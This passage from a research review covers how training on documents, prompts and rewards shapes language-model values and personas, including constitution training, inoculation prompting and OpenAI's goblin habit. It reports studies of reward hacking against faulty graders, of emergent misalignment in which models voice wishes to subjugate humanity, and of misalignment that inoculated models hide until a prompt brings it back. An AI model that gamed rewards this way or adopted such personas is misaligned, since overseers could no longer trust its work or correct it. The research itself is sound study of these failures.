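Modern models go through a great deal of reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, so values learned from documents are useful only if they last through it. Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a Claude Haiku-sized model. The baseline trained on ordinary conversations and agentic tasks. Another version trained on constitution documents first and then on the same data. The other two followed the documents with conversations about avoiding harm or about the model's own values. All four then went through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The baseline improved, but the three versions trained on documents stayed ahead of it throughout.

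The first two versions differed only in the documents, so this is good evidence that the documents had a lasting effect. The test was favourable, though, because the reinforcement learning rewarded much the same behaviour that the constitution describes. The researchers don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating.

A less favourable test produced a different result. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers used a model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that behaved well, another on the same amount about AIs that behaved badly, and a third on neither. They then trained all three on mathematics, programming and reasoning, without any safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy trained on good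 behaviour scored best and the copy trained on bad behaviour scored worst. On realistic agentic tests, the three copies' average scores were indistinguishable.

Both sets of documents raised or maintained scores on the conversational tests, and the copy trained on documents about bad AIs even did best on one test. OpenAI suggests that training on any text about alignment may make the subject more salient to a model. For blackmail, however, the documents about good AIs worked better than those about bad ones, as one would expect from Anthropic's results. The documents were also fictional scenarios rather than discussions of a specification, so the experiment doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's.

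The type of reinforcement learning seems to matter more than the amount of text. When Baines and colleagues trained a Gemma model on ambiguous shipping decisions with ordinary fine-tuning, charter documents increased charter-following by 34 percentage points. With reinforcement learning on the same kind of decisions and no chain of thought, the increase was 8 points. A version that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter word for word, used it to narrow down the crews, and then chose the cheapest one anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

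Reinforcement learning can also produce broadly good behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The improvements extended to subjects outside the training and persisted under adversarial pressure. A sufficiently varied set of examples can rule out many wrong objectives, even if in principle it may still fit more than one.

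### The same statement as a prompt and as documents

The closest thing to a direct comparison between prompts and documents concerns reward hacking, which is earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the task, such as ending a program before its tests run. Models that learn to do this can start misbehaving in unrelated situations. Earlier work found that training with a system prompt that calls these hacks acceptable prevents the wider misbehaviour, presumably because the model no longer learns that it is the kind of AI that breaks rules.

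In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to move that message into the weights of Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a helpful way to find weaknesses in software. By the usual measures, the trained model had internalised the message. It approved of reward hacking when asked, applied the idea to related tasks and defended it in debates.

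They then trained it to hack. Models given the prompt behaved about as well after learning to hack as models that never learned to. Although the documents described reward hacking in terms similar to the prompt's, models trained on them behaved worse than models that had received neither. On a combined score for misalignment, the four document-trained runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, and the five runs with neither ranged from 0.25 to 0.36.

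The prompt had the advantage of being present throughout the training that caused the problem, whereas the documents came earlier. Jose and Stastny think the main difficulty was overriding the model's existing link between cheating and bad character. When they used documents to create a new link, between reward hacking and particular ethical positions, the trained models adopted those positions. If they are right, documents should work best for parts of a constitution that are new to the model, and worst for parts that contradict what the model learned in pretraining.

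Training on documents can also create unwanted links between traits. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained models on documents about invented characters with two unrelated traits. One character was an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. The models showed neither trait after training on the documents alone. When they were then trained only to show an interest in quantum mechanics, they also began to say that they wanted to subjugate humanity. Across three characters and two models, the second trait appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, and never in models that had not trained on the documents.

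A prompt could trigger the second trait too. When Hahm and colleagues instructed the document-trained models to show only the first trait, the second appeared in 45% to 56% of answers. An operator who writes a harmless system prompt for such a model could therefore get behaviour that the prompt doesn't mention. Training the model against the second trait beforehand prevented it from appearing, but the researchers could do this only because they already knew what to look for.

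## Historical characters that are prompted, fine-tuned or trained from a constitution

The charter experiment by Baines and colleagues showed that interviewing a model is a poor way to find out what training has changed. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, also looked at a model's internal activations. They gave the model the same historical characters in several ways, including a system prompt, fine-tuning and training from a constitution, and checked whether it came to treat the characters' mistaken beliefs as true.

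### What the character should believe

The researchers chose historical characters because it is easier to say what Charles Darwin believed in 1882 than what a fictional wizard believes. Their 15 main characters are ten real people, from Thucydides to Richard Nixon, and five generic figures, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, a language model wrote 120 statements of each of four kinds. These are examples for Darwin:

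| | Darwin would agree | Darwin would disagree |
|---|---|---|
| False today | An invisible aether carries light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

Most of the analysis compares the two kinds of false statement, which cover similar topics and get about equal ratings from the original model. So if a model playing Darwin treats the existence of the aether as closer to the truth than the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth, the character is probably the reason.

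The system prompt gave the character's name, period, way of speaking and limits of knowledge. For fine-tuning, Claude Sonnet 4 answered the same 300 questions in the voice of each character, and Sturgeon and colleagues trained the model on the answers. Some questions, such as whether people can truly change, had nothing to do with the character's work. The most intensive method came from *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), which distills a written constitution for the character.

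### Truth probes

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states. To build one, researchers give the model many plain statements, such as which language people speak in a certain town, and record the hidden state h at one layer. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that the score

$$s(h) = w\cdot h + b$$

is high for true statements and low for false ones. This works because models represent true and false statements differently, and the difference lies in roughly the same direction for many topics. A probe fitted on towns and languages can therefore sort statements about other subjects too.

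The raw score has no natural unit, so the researchers rescale it:

$$z = \frac{s-\bar s_{\text{false}}}{\bar s_{\text{true}}-\bar s_{\text{false}}}$$

The bars mark averages over ordinary false and true statements. An average false statement then scores 0 and an average true one scores 1. The probe shift is the change in z after training.

Sturgeon and colleagues combine the probe with two behavioural tests. In the challenge test, they insert a false claim into the conversation as if the model had already made it, and the user replies, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A judge model decides whether the next reply defends the claim. In the other test, they ask a question whose answer depends on the claim and check whether the model reasons as if the claim were true.

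### Similar performances, different commitment

On Llama 3.3 70B, prompting and fine-tuning both produced convincing characters. A judge model found that the prompted model spoke as the character in 100% of its answers and the fine-tuned model in 98.4%. But the fine-tuned model matched the character's worldview better, which the judge scored at 87 out of 100, compared with 59 for the prompted model.

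An evaluator with only these figures would conclude that fine-tuning had put Darwin into the model. The other tests give a different picture:

| Training | Probe shift | False claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | +0.05 | 14% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% |

After fine-tuning, falsehoods that the character would have believed scored 0.43 on the probe's scale, while statements that were true in the character's time and remain true scored 0.86. The fine-tuned model reasoned consistently from its false claims only 36% of the time. Prompting did no better, since models defended a larger share of claims as the depth of the method increased, from the prompt-based methods to Open Character Training.

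The fine-tuned model usually withdrew a claim while staying in character. When the user questioned the aether, the model playing Darwin answered, "I confess I am no physicist", and said that the question was beyond his competence. The fine-tuned models defended 65% of the true statements that the researchers tested in the same way, so Victorian modesty alone doesn't explain the withdrawals. The models gave up claims that they had learned were false before they played a character.

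The model trained with Open Character Training defended its falsehoods about as often as the fine-tuned models defended truths. Its probe scores also fell for truths the character would have rejected, such as continental drift. Prompting and ordinary fine-tuning had no clear effect of this kind.

In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. OpenAI suggests that this happens because the training strengthens a misaligned persona. Sturgeon and colleagues included such a model to check that their measures could detect a large change. It reasoned from its false claims 82% of the time. Its score for defending claims isn't directly comparable with the others, because the researchers tested it on different claims, many of them about denying atrocities or praising dictators. It defended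 35% of ordinary true statements, fewer than the fine-tuned characters did.

The same model gave misaligned answers to only 6% of open questions. The challenge test measures whether a model stands by a claim already in the conversation, which is weak evidence of how often the model would make that claim unprompted.

### Limits of the comparison

Both the fine-tuned model and the Open Character Training model still had the character's system prompt in their input during these tests, so the results compare the prompt alone with the same prompt plus training. This is closer to a reintroduction test than to a test of context distillation. Without the prompt, the Darwin model might defend fewer of Darwin's errors or revert to an ordinary assistant.

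The probe also may not measure belief. Falsehoods that the characters would have believed scored about 0.38 before any training, far above the average false statement. The original model presumably doesn't believe in the aether to any degree, so the probe may be responding partly to how plausible a statement sounds. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

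The prompted model gives another reason for caution. In raw units, the system prompt lowered scores by 0.91 for falsehoods the character would have believed, by 1.88 for falsehoods he would have rejected, and by 1.61 for true statements he accepted. The gap between the two kinds of falsehood had the same sign for all 15 characters, so the prompt does make the model distinguish between them. But asking a model to play Darwin can hardly make it doubt natural selection, so some of these changes must come from the new context rather than from a change of belief.

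The size of the shift depends heavily on how the researchers measure it. For Open Character Training, they calculated how much more the probe scores rose for the character's own falsehoods than for falsehoods he would have rejected. The original model's probe and scale gave +0.04 at one layer, a probe retrained on the new model gave +0.20, and the original probe with a new scale gave +0.39. All three are positive, and most of the effect remained after the researchers removed the direction in the hidden states that separates the two kinds of falsehood by topic. I trust the sign of the +0.12 in the table and its place in the ranking, but not its exact size.

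The behavioural results don't depend on the probe, and the gap between 14% and 62% is too large to dismiss. The two measures are also correlated across individual statements. Fine-tuned models defended about 7% of claims whose probe score was one standard deviation below average, and about 27% of those one standard deviation above.

Beliefs are different from goals, though. A model could come to believe that the aether exists without pursuing any goal, and a dosing model can protect people from wrong doses without any unusual belief about medicine. A truth probe can't detect a goal directly, because "protect people from wrong doses" is neither true nor false. The study is still relevant to distilled goals because it shows that two models can play a character almost equally well but respond very differently when somebody objects.

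### How Open Character Training works

Maiya and colleagues developed the method for assistants' personalities, using three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They wrote constitutions for 11 personas, including a sarcastic assistant, a loving one and a malicious one that hides bad advice behind a helpful manner. Each constitution lists about ten first-person statements. The humorous assistant's includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

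The next stage is distillation:

1. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a question with the constitution in its system prompt. The researchers write the opening of its private reasoning for it, so that it starts by considering how to express its traits.
2. The student answers the same question without any such instructions.
3. The researchers delete the system prompt and the reasoning, then train the student to prefer the teacher's answer to its own.

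The questions come from a general collection and from a set written to bring out each statement in the constitution. Adding the second set made training much more efficient, which is consistent with the problem with prompt baking's general questions.

For the last step, Maiya and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), a way of training on pairs of better and worse answers. Its basic loss is

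$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{p_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)}{p_0(y^{+}\mid x)}-\ln\frac{p_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)}{p_0(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where y⁺ is the teacher's answer, y⁻ is the student's own, p₀ is the student before training and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The bracket measures how far training has moved the student towards the teacher's answer and away from its old one. With β at 0.1, as here, the loss starts at ln 2, or about 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the bracket reaches 20 nats and to 0.02 at 40 nats.

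The KL divergence is lowest when the student matches the teacher, but the DPO loss keeps falling as the student gives the chosen answer a higher probability relative to the rejected one. The researchers added a KL penalty for stability, but the method can still give a student a stronger character than the prompted teacher had. It also trains the student away from its usual way of talking, which imitation alone does only indirectly.

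In the introspection stage, the distilled student writes about itself. It answers each of ten requests 1,000 times, including one for an encyclopedia-style biography of its character and values. It also holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then fine-tune the student on these 12,000 texts. In one text, a Llama model with a nonchalant persona wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight principles for its behavior.

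The student writes these texts with the constitution back in its system prompt. The researchers remove the constitution before training, leaving only a short note in the self-conversations to explain who is talking. This is in effect a second round of distillation, as in prompt pursuit. The texts also describe the character's values explicitly, much like the documents Anthropic wrote about its constitution, whereas the answers in the distillation stage mostly show the character acting on them.

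This may explain why the method produced more commitment than plain fine-tuning in the historical experiment. The amount of training may also explain it. Maiya and colleagues used about 14 million tokens per persona in their two training stages, while the fine-tuned historical characters learned from 300 short answers each. But more answers of the same kind don't seem to be enough. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on 7,049 answers in the character of Ada Lovelace, it defended only 3% of her mistaken beliefs. That result covers only one character, though, and 7,049 short answers probably still contain far fewer than 14 million tokens.

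### Asking the model to drop the character

Maiya and colleagues compared their trained models with the same models given the constitution as a system prompt. They also tried activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the hidden states to push the model towards a trait. Every model answered 500 ordinary requests, each followed by one of eight instructions meant to break the character, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." A classifier then predicted which of the 11 personas had written the reply. It had no category for an ordinary assistant, so it did badly whenever a model dropped its character.

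The prompted models often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering kept models in character much better on Llama and Gemma but worked poorly on Qwen. The trained models stayed in character best on average, and those trained with the introspection stage did better than those trained with distillation alone.

Keeping the character may not always have been the right response. Some of the eight instructions ask the model to answer in the way that feels most like itself. A prompted model complies by dropping its character, because its default persona hasn't changed, while a trained model may comply by staying sarcastic, because sarcasm is now its default. But other instructions ask for a neutral tone or for the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and a model that stays sarcastic in those cases is ignoring a reasonable request. The average over all eight therefore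 mixes robustness with disobedience. An operator who trains a playful character into a shopping site's model might find that customers with a serious complaint can no longer turn it off.

Another test put a reply from the original model at the start of the conversation, and the user then said, "Tell me more." A distilled model often continued in the original's plain style. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines two kinds of error and equals 1 when there are none:

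| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| With introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Distillation alone probably suffers here from the exposure bias that on-policy training tries to fix. The student generated the introspection texts itself, and some run to ten turns. The additional training may also have helped simply because there was more of it, and Maiya and colleagues recommend varying the amount and source of this data to find out.

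A judge model rated the trained Llama's replies more coherent than the prompted model's in 89% of comparisons, compared with 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. Prompted Llama and Qwen tended to exaggerate their traits, so here training improved on prompting. However, the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also written the training answers and may have been biased toward text like its own. The paper acknowledges this risk of circularity.

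The personas also changed behaviour that the constitutions don't mention. The researchers let each model choose silently between two traits, such as being pedantic or supportive, and had a judge work out which it had chosen. Training made the models choose the traits in their constitution more often and the opposite traits less often, although the constitutions describe only the wanted traits. In one example, several Llama personas still refused to say where to buy steroids, and only the manner of the refusal changed.

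Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of general ability except with the malicious persona, whose constitution encourages misleading answers. Their scores show slightly more loss than that. Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with a persona devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4% with the loving one, and both drops are well outside the margin of error. However, its score on a common-sense test rose by about ten points.

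### Larger models and stubborn defaults

Prompts may hold a character better in larger models than in the three that Maiya and colleagues used, which all have fewer than ten billion parameters. In *PersonaScope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 as Voldemort and as Stalin. A two-sentence system prompt matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on every measure of identity, including whether the model stayed in character when a user asked it to step out of the role. A reader of their post objected that Maiya and colleagues had found a large advantage for training, and wondered whether model size explained the difference. The difference in method could also explain it, since Berczi and colleagues used plain fine-tuning without the constitution or the introspection stage. Their results are preliminary, with 8 samples per question in most cases.

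The model's default persona also seems to matter. When system prompts set the character, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.35 for how deeply it took on the role, compared with 0.96 for Llama 3.3 70B. Haiku rarely refused outright, but it kept talking like Claude. Berczi and colleagues think Anthropic's character training is the likely cause. If so, a well-trained default persona can limit how deeply a model takes on a prompted character, although *The Assistant Axis* found that post-training ties models only loosely to their default.

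Their results also show that a model can use a character's name without always behaving like the character. Versions of GPT-4.1 all introduced themselves as Voldemort, whichever method had produced the character. But when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the prompted and fine-tuned versions gave advice, while the version made from examples in its context refused.

### Paranoid models

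A model prompted to play a character can also alternate between that character and its default persona. Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, told Qwen 2.5 to act paranoid. It made suspicious remarks but interrupted them to say that, as an AI, it wasn't really experiencing paranoia, and it often ended by urging the user to seek professional help.

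The fine-tuned version did neither. When the researchers asked whether people were trying to harm it, the model described a boss who had stopped speaking to it and friends who were spreading rumours, though it had no instruction to act paranoid.

Each of the 1,000 training examples described an everyday situation, such as a neighbour looking at the house, and offered four numbered responses. The model learned to output the number of a suspicious response, and the data contained no paranoid speech for it to copy. On Llama 3 8B, the same training raised the average probability of threatening interpretations to 89%, compared with 18% for a model trained to choose the healthy responses.

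The change was fairly specific. On questionnaires designed for people, paranoid Qwen put 92% of its probability on paranoid answers but only 23% on depressed ones. Training on depressed choices produced the reverse pattern. The divergence from the healthy model was about four times as large on sentences about the self and other people as on unrelated factual ones. It was still above zero on the factual sentences.

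The contrast over disclaimers is weaker evidence, because Milano and Marocco describe it without counting how often each model interrupted itself with a disclaimer. They also inferred the deeper change from the models' outputs, without examining internal states. Three passes through training data whose only correct outputs were single digits may have made the model less likely to add disclaimers, regardless of what the digits stood for.

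This is also not context distillation, because the fine-tuned model was not trained on the prompted model's replies. A student trained to match the prompted Qwen would have learned the disclaimers along with the suspicion. A developer who wanted to distill a character without these interruptions would first have to filter out the replies that contain them, as Sturgeon and colleagues did when they discarded and regenerated every training answer that broke character.

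## OpenAI's Nerdy personality and behaviour that outlived its prompt

In most cases so far, developers wanted a behaviour to continue after they removed the prompt. At OpenAI, a behaviour continued by accident. The company rewarded ChatGPT for a playful style only when one system prompt was present, but the model began to mention goblins in conversations without that prompt. A later model, which OpenAI never released with the prompt, mentioned them even more.

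### How the goblins spread

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first noticed the habit in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

A larger rise came with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI traced much of it to users who had selected ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality option. Its system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The parts of the prompt that OpenAI has published don't mention creatures.

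The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. The word came up about 78 times as often per response with the Nerdy prompt as without it, since (66.7/2.5) ÷ (33.3/97.5) ≈ 78. The other third of the mentions were in responses to users who had not chosen the personality.

The cause was a reward that OpenAI used in reinforcement learning to encourage the Nerdy style. The company compared answers to the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

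OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as training went on, mentions of goblins and gremlins without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, but suppose the rate with the prompt rose from 1% to 10% and the rate without it rose from 0.01% to 0.1%. Both rates would have grown tenfold, although nearly all the additional mentions would have appeared under the prompt.

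This pattern suggests what training changed. The rate at which the model mentions goblins can be written as

$$\ln P(\text{goblin}) = a + b\,n$$

where n is 1 with the Nerdy prompt and 0 without it. A habit that stayed with the prompt would have raised only b. Equal relative growth means that a rose and b stayed about the same. In other words, the reward strengthened a general tendency to mention goblins, and the prompt went on multiplying that tendency as before.

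OpenAI thinks later training spread the habit. Developers often reuse answers from reinforcement learning as examples for fine-tuning. Some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins, so a model trained on them would mention goblins more often, and its answers could end up in the next set of examples. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

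OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. That model mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left the Nerdy responses out of the comparison. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its programming tool. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that this instruction appeared twice and banned mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". OpenAI has published a command for users who want to delete the instruction, but no figures on how well it works.

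Mentioning goblins is a learned response, so the case is evidence about how far a trained behaviour spreads beyond its prompt, not about how objectives transfer. The behaviour was also easy to notice, and people could search for the word. If a reward had favoured something less conspicuous, such as agreeing with the user slightly too often, there would have been no specific word to search for.

### With and without the prompt

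In each of these methods, a model or a person produces answers and the developer then trains a model on them. The prompt can be present or absent at either stage, which gives four combinations:

| | Prompt present in training | Prompt absent in training |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt present when answers are generated | The Nerdy reward | Context distillation |
| Prompt absent when answers are generated | Inoculation prompting | Ordinary fine-tuning |

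Context distillation moves a prompt's effect into the weights by generating responses with the prompt and then training the model on them without it, as Anthropic did with its ethics prompts. With the Nerdy reward, the prompt was there at both stages, so OpenAI might reasonably have expected the habit to appear only when the prompt was present.

The reuse of training data is harder to classify as context distillation, because OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy answers still had their system prompt when they went into the fine-tuning data. If the prompt was missing, OpenAI was doing context distillation unintentionally, and we would expect GPT-5.5 to mention goblins. If the prompt was still there, the habit must have spread again to answers without it. Some of the data may also have come from conversations that never had the prompt, since those also mentioned goblins more often by then.

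### Inoculation prompting

Developers use inoculation prompting when training data shows behaviour they don't want the model to learn. They leave the answers unchanged, add a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, train on the result, and remove the prompt before using the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added prompt, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English, though often still in capitals.

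Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the Spanish less surprising, which leaves less pressure on the weights to change. The usual fine-tuning loss, −ln p, shows how this could work. If a model chooses between two languages and gives Spanish probability p, each Spanish example pushes up the log-odds of Spanish with strength 1 − p. Suppose the model answers in Spanish 1% of the time without the prompt and 95% with it. The push is then 0.99 without the prompt and 0.05 with it. Context distillation uses the same effect in the opposite direction, by removing the prompt so that the answers become surprising again.

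If this explanation is right, the prompt has to describe the behaviour. Tan and colleagues found this to be so when they trained models on insecure code, which tends to cause emergent misalignment. Prompts that mentioned malice or hidden errors prevented most of the misalignment, but a similar prompt that mentioned neither did not. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts which brought out more of the behaviour before training usually gave better protection. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of their five tests. In the fifth, none of the prompts brought out the behaviour. The wording also had effects that are hard to predict. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery of the user much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

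According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. In reinforcement learning, the inoculation prompt can also be present while the model writes its answers, as in the Nerdy case. But an inoculation prompt explicitly asks for the rewarded behaviour, while the Nerdy prompt asked for playfulness and, as far as we know, never for goblins. When a prompt accounts for only part of what the reward favours, training builds the rest into the weights.

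Inoculation mostly hides the unwanted behaviour rather than preventing the model from learning it. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained a 7B Qwen model on five sets of harmful advice, using the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The inoculated models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. Some of this increase may be obedience, since the models were told to be evil. But obedience can't explain why "You write secure code" also brought out misalignment in Tan's models. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, likewise found that prompts with the same form as the inoculation prompt could trigger misalignment even when they had the opposite meaning.

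Africa and Holmes tried to stop users from triggering the behaviour by replacing the English prompt with a new token that nobody can type, and deleting the token before deployment. In one test on dangerous sports advice, typing the English description produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after a version of ordinary inoculation, and 0.1% after theirs. The method failed for sycophancy and harassment. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a similar "quarantine" token, but an ordinary system prompt containing the words "quarantine mode" was enough to bring the behaviour out.

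### The Persona Hierarchy Model

Some behaviours trained under a prompt appear only with that prompt, while others spread beyond it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, attribute the difference to the default persona, the character a model shows when it has no system prompt. *The Assistant Axis* had earlier made it possible to compare this persona with others by extracting activation patterns for hundreds of character types and locating the default assistant among them.

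Zhao and colleagues propose that a model's default persona influences its behaviour under every prompt, and that each prompt adds a local persona on top. In their account, training under a prompt close to the default changes the default persona, so the new behaviour appears under every prompt. If the prompt describes a very different character, training mostly changes the local persona, and the behaviour appears only under that prompt.

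To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, keeping mathematical reasoning short, confirming users' answers to sums, and cheating on programming tests. They trained a separate adapter under each of 15 system prompts, which ranged from "You are a helpful assistant" to an amnesiac, an angel and a string of gibberish. That made 120 fine-tuned models. For each one they measured narrowness,

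$$\Delta(s)=B(s)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s'\in S}B(s')$$

where B(s) is how often the behaviour appears under the training prompt s, and S contains the other test prompts, apart from any that ask for the behaviour. A model that mentions goblins in 60% of answers under its training prompt and 5% elsewhere has a narrowness of 55 percentage points. (For reasoning length they used the relative difference in length.)

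Before any fine-tuning, they measured each prompt's distance from the default. They ran the model on 10,000 web texts with the prompt in place and averaged its hidden states at the last input token. They then measured the cosine distance between this average and the one for no system prompt in the middle layers.

Behaviours trained under more distant prompts were narrower. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Rank correlations, which are less sensitive to a few extreme prompts, were 0.60 and 0.47. These estimates are rough because there were only 15 prompts per behaviour. Zhao and colleagues say that distance can rank training prompts but can't predict how far a particular behaviour will spread.

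The goblin data came from context distillation. Qwen3-4B wrote the answers with a prompt that described a nerdy, playful mentor and told it always to include the word "Goblin". The researchers then replaced that instruction with one of the 15 prompts for training. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under that prompt and in 39% under others. After training with a more specialised prompt, it mentioned goblins almost exclusively under that prompt. The scope of a distilled instruction therefore depends partly on what else is in the student's input, a factor that most researchers working on context distillation ignore.

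### Where the behaviour sits in the model

Activation patching gives some evidence that narrow and broad behaviours work differently inside the model. Zhao and colleagues gave a fine-tuned model and the original model the same input, then replaced some of the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the original's. If this makes the behaviour rarer, those activations were helping to produce it.

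They patched either the system prompt and the marker that opens the user's turn, or the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which is the same whatever the prompt says. For narrow goblin models, patching the system prompt greatly reduced goblin mentions, and patching the assistant's marker did little. The model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" showed the opposite pattern. Reward hacking was broader, and patching the assistant's marker at a single layer of that model cut the rate from 72% to 46%.

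This fits the idea of a shared part and a local part, but it doesn't show that the shared part is a persona. A general habit unrelated to character would presumably also be active just before the assistant starts to reply.

Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance directly. Before teaching a behaviour, they trained the model to respond to 8,000 web texts under a given prompt as it would with no system prompt. This reverses the roles in context distillation, since the student has the prompt and the teacher doesn't. Behaviours learned afterwards were broader in all nine cases. For a prompt describing a playful mentor, the narrowness of reward hacking fell from 18.5 points to about zero.

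For goblins under the same prompt, narrowness fell only from 61.9 to 51.3, even though the distance from the default shrank by 94%. If distance were the main cause, the goblins should have spread much further.

### Do the goblins fit the explanation?

The playful mentor prompt is the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. In Zhao's experiment, a habit of mentioning goblins that was learned under this prompt appeared almost only when the prompt was present, but at OpenAI the habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. The model therefore seems to fail on the case that inspired the experiment.

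The findings conflict partly because each group measured spread differently. By Zhao's measure, OpenAI's goblins were also narrow, since they were about 78 times as common with the prompt as without it. In one set of Zhao's experiments, models trained under specialised prompts mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers with the training prompt and 0.4% with other prompts, which counts as very narrow. But 0.4% is one answer in 250, which is presumably far more often than an ordinary chatbot mentions goblins, and people would notice that rate in a product with as many users as ChatGPT.

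Earlier training may also have mattered. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, and then trained it again on goblins under a specialised prompt. These are the percentages of answers that mentioned goblins:

| Training | With the specialised prompt | With other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2 | 46.4 |
| Specialised prompt only | 63.8 | 0.4 |
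| No system prompt, then specialised prompt | 72.8 | 68.0 |

The specialised training by itself had little effect under other prompts, but when it followed the earlier training, it raised goblin mentions under those prompts by about 22 points. So once a model has a habit by default, rewarding that habit under a distant prompt can strengthen it under other prompts too. ChatGPT was already mentioning goblins more often after GPT-5.1, so the later Nerdy training may have strengthened an existing habit of its default persona. This would fit the equal relative growth that OpenAI observed. It doesn't explain how the habit first reached the default persona, and OpenAI has published nothing that would test this explanation.

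### Holding the default persona still

If behaviours spread by changing the default persona, a developer could prevent the spread by keeping that persona fixed. Zhao and colleagues do this with persona-preserving regularization (PPR), an extra term in the loss:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The task loss applies to answers under the training prompt. The second term penalizes departures from the model's original behaviour p₀ on inputs without a system prompt. No-context anchoring, the remedy for the harm that occurs when a prompt returns, also adds a KL term for a condition that the main loss ignores, but it keeps prompted replies close to unprompted ones.

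PPR worked well in fine-tuning. When Qwen learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", PPR cut the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56% to 61%. For reward hacking in Llama, PPR cut the rate under other prompts from 87.1% to 24.5%, which is still high.

They then tried reinforcement learning on programming problems with a faulty grader. The grader accepted any test function that ran without an error, including one the model had written, so the model could earn full reward without solving the problem. They trained with an expert-programmer prompt, except in the inoculation runs, where the prompt described the loophole and allowed the model to use it. The ranges below cover four test prompts, one of which forbade reward hacking.

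| Method | Reward hacking | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 37–43% |
| Reinforcement learning | 42–55% | 43–45% |
| With a general KL penalty | 0% | 39–42% |
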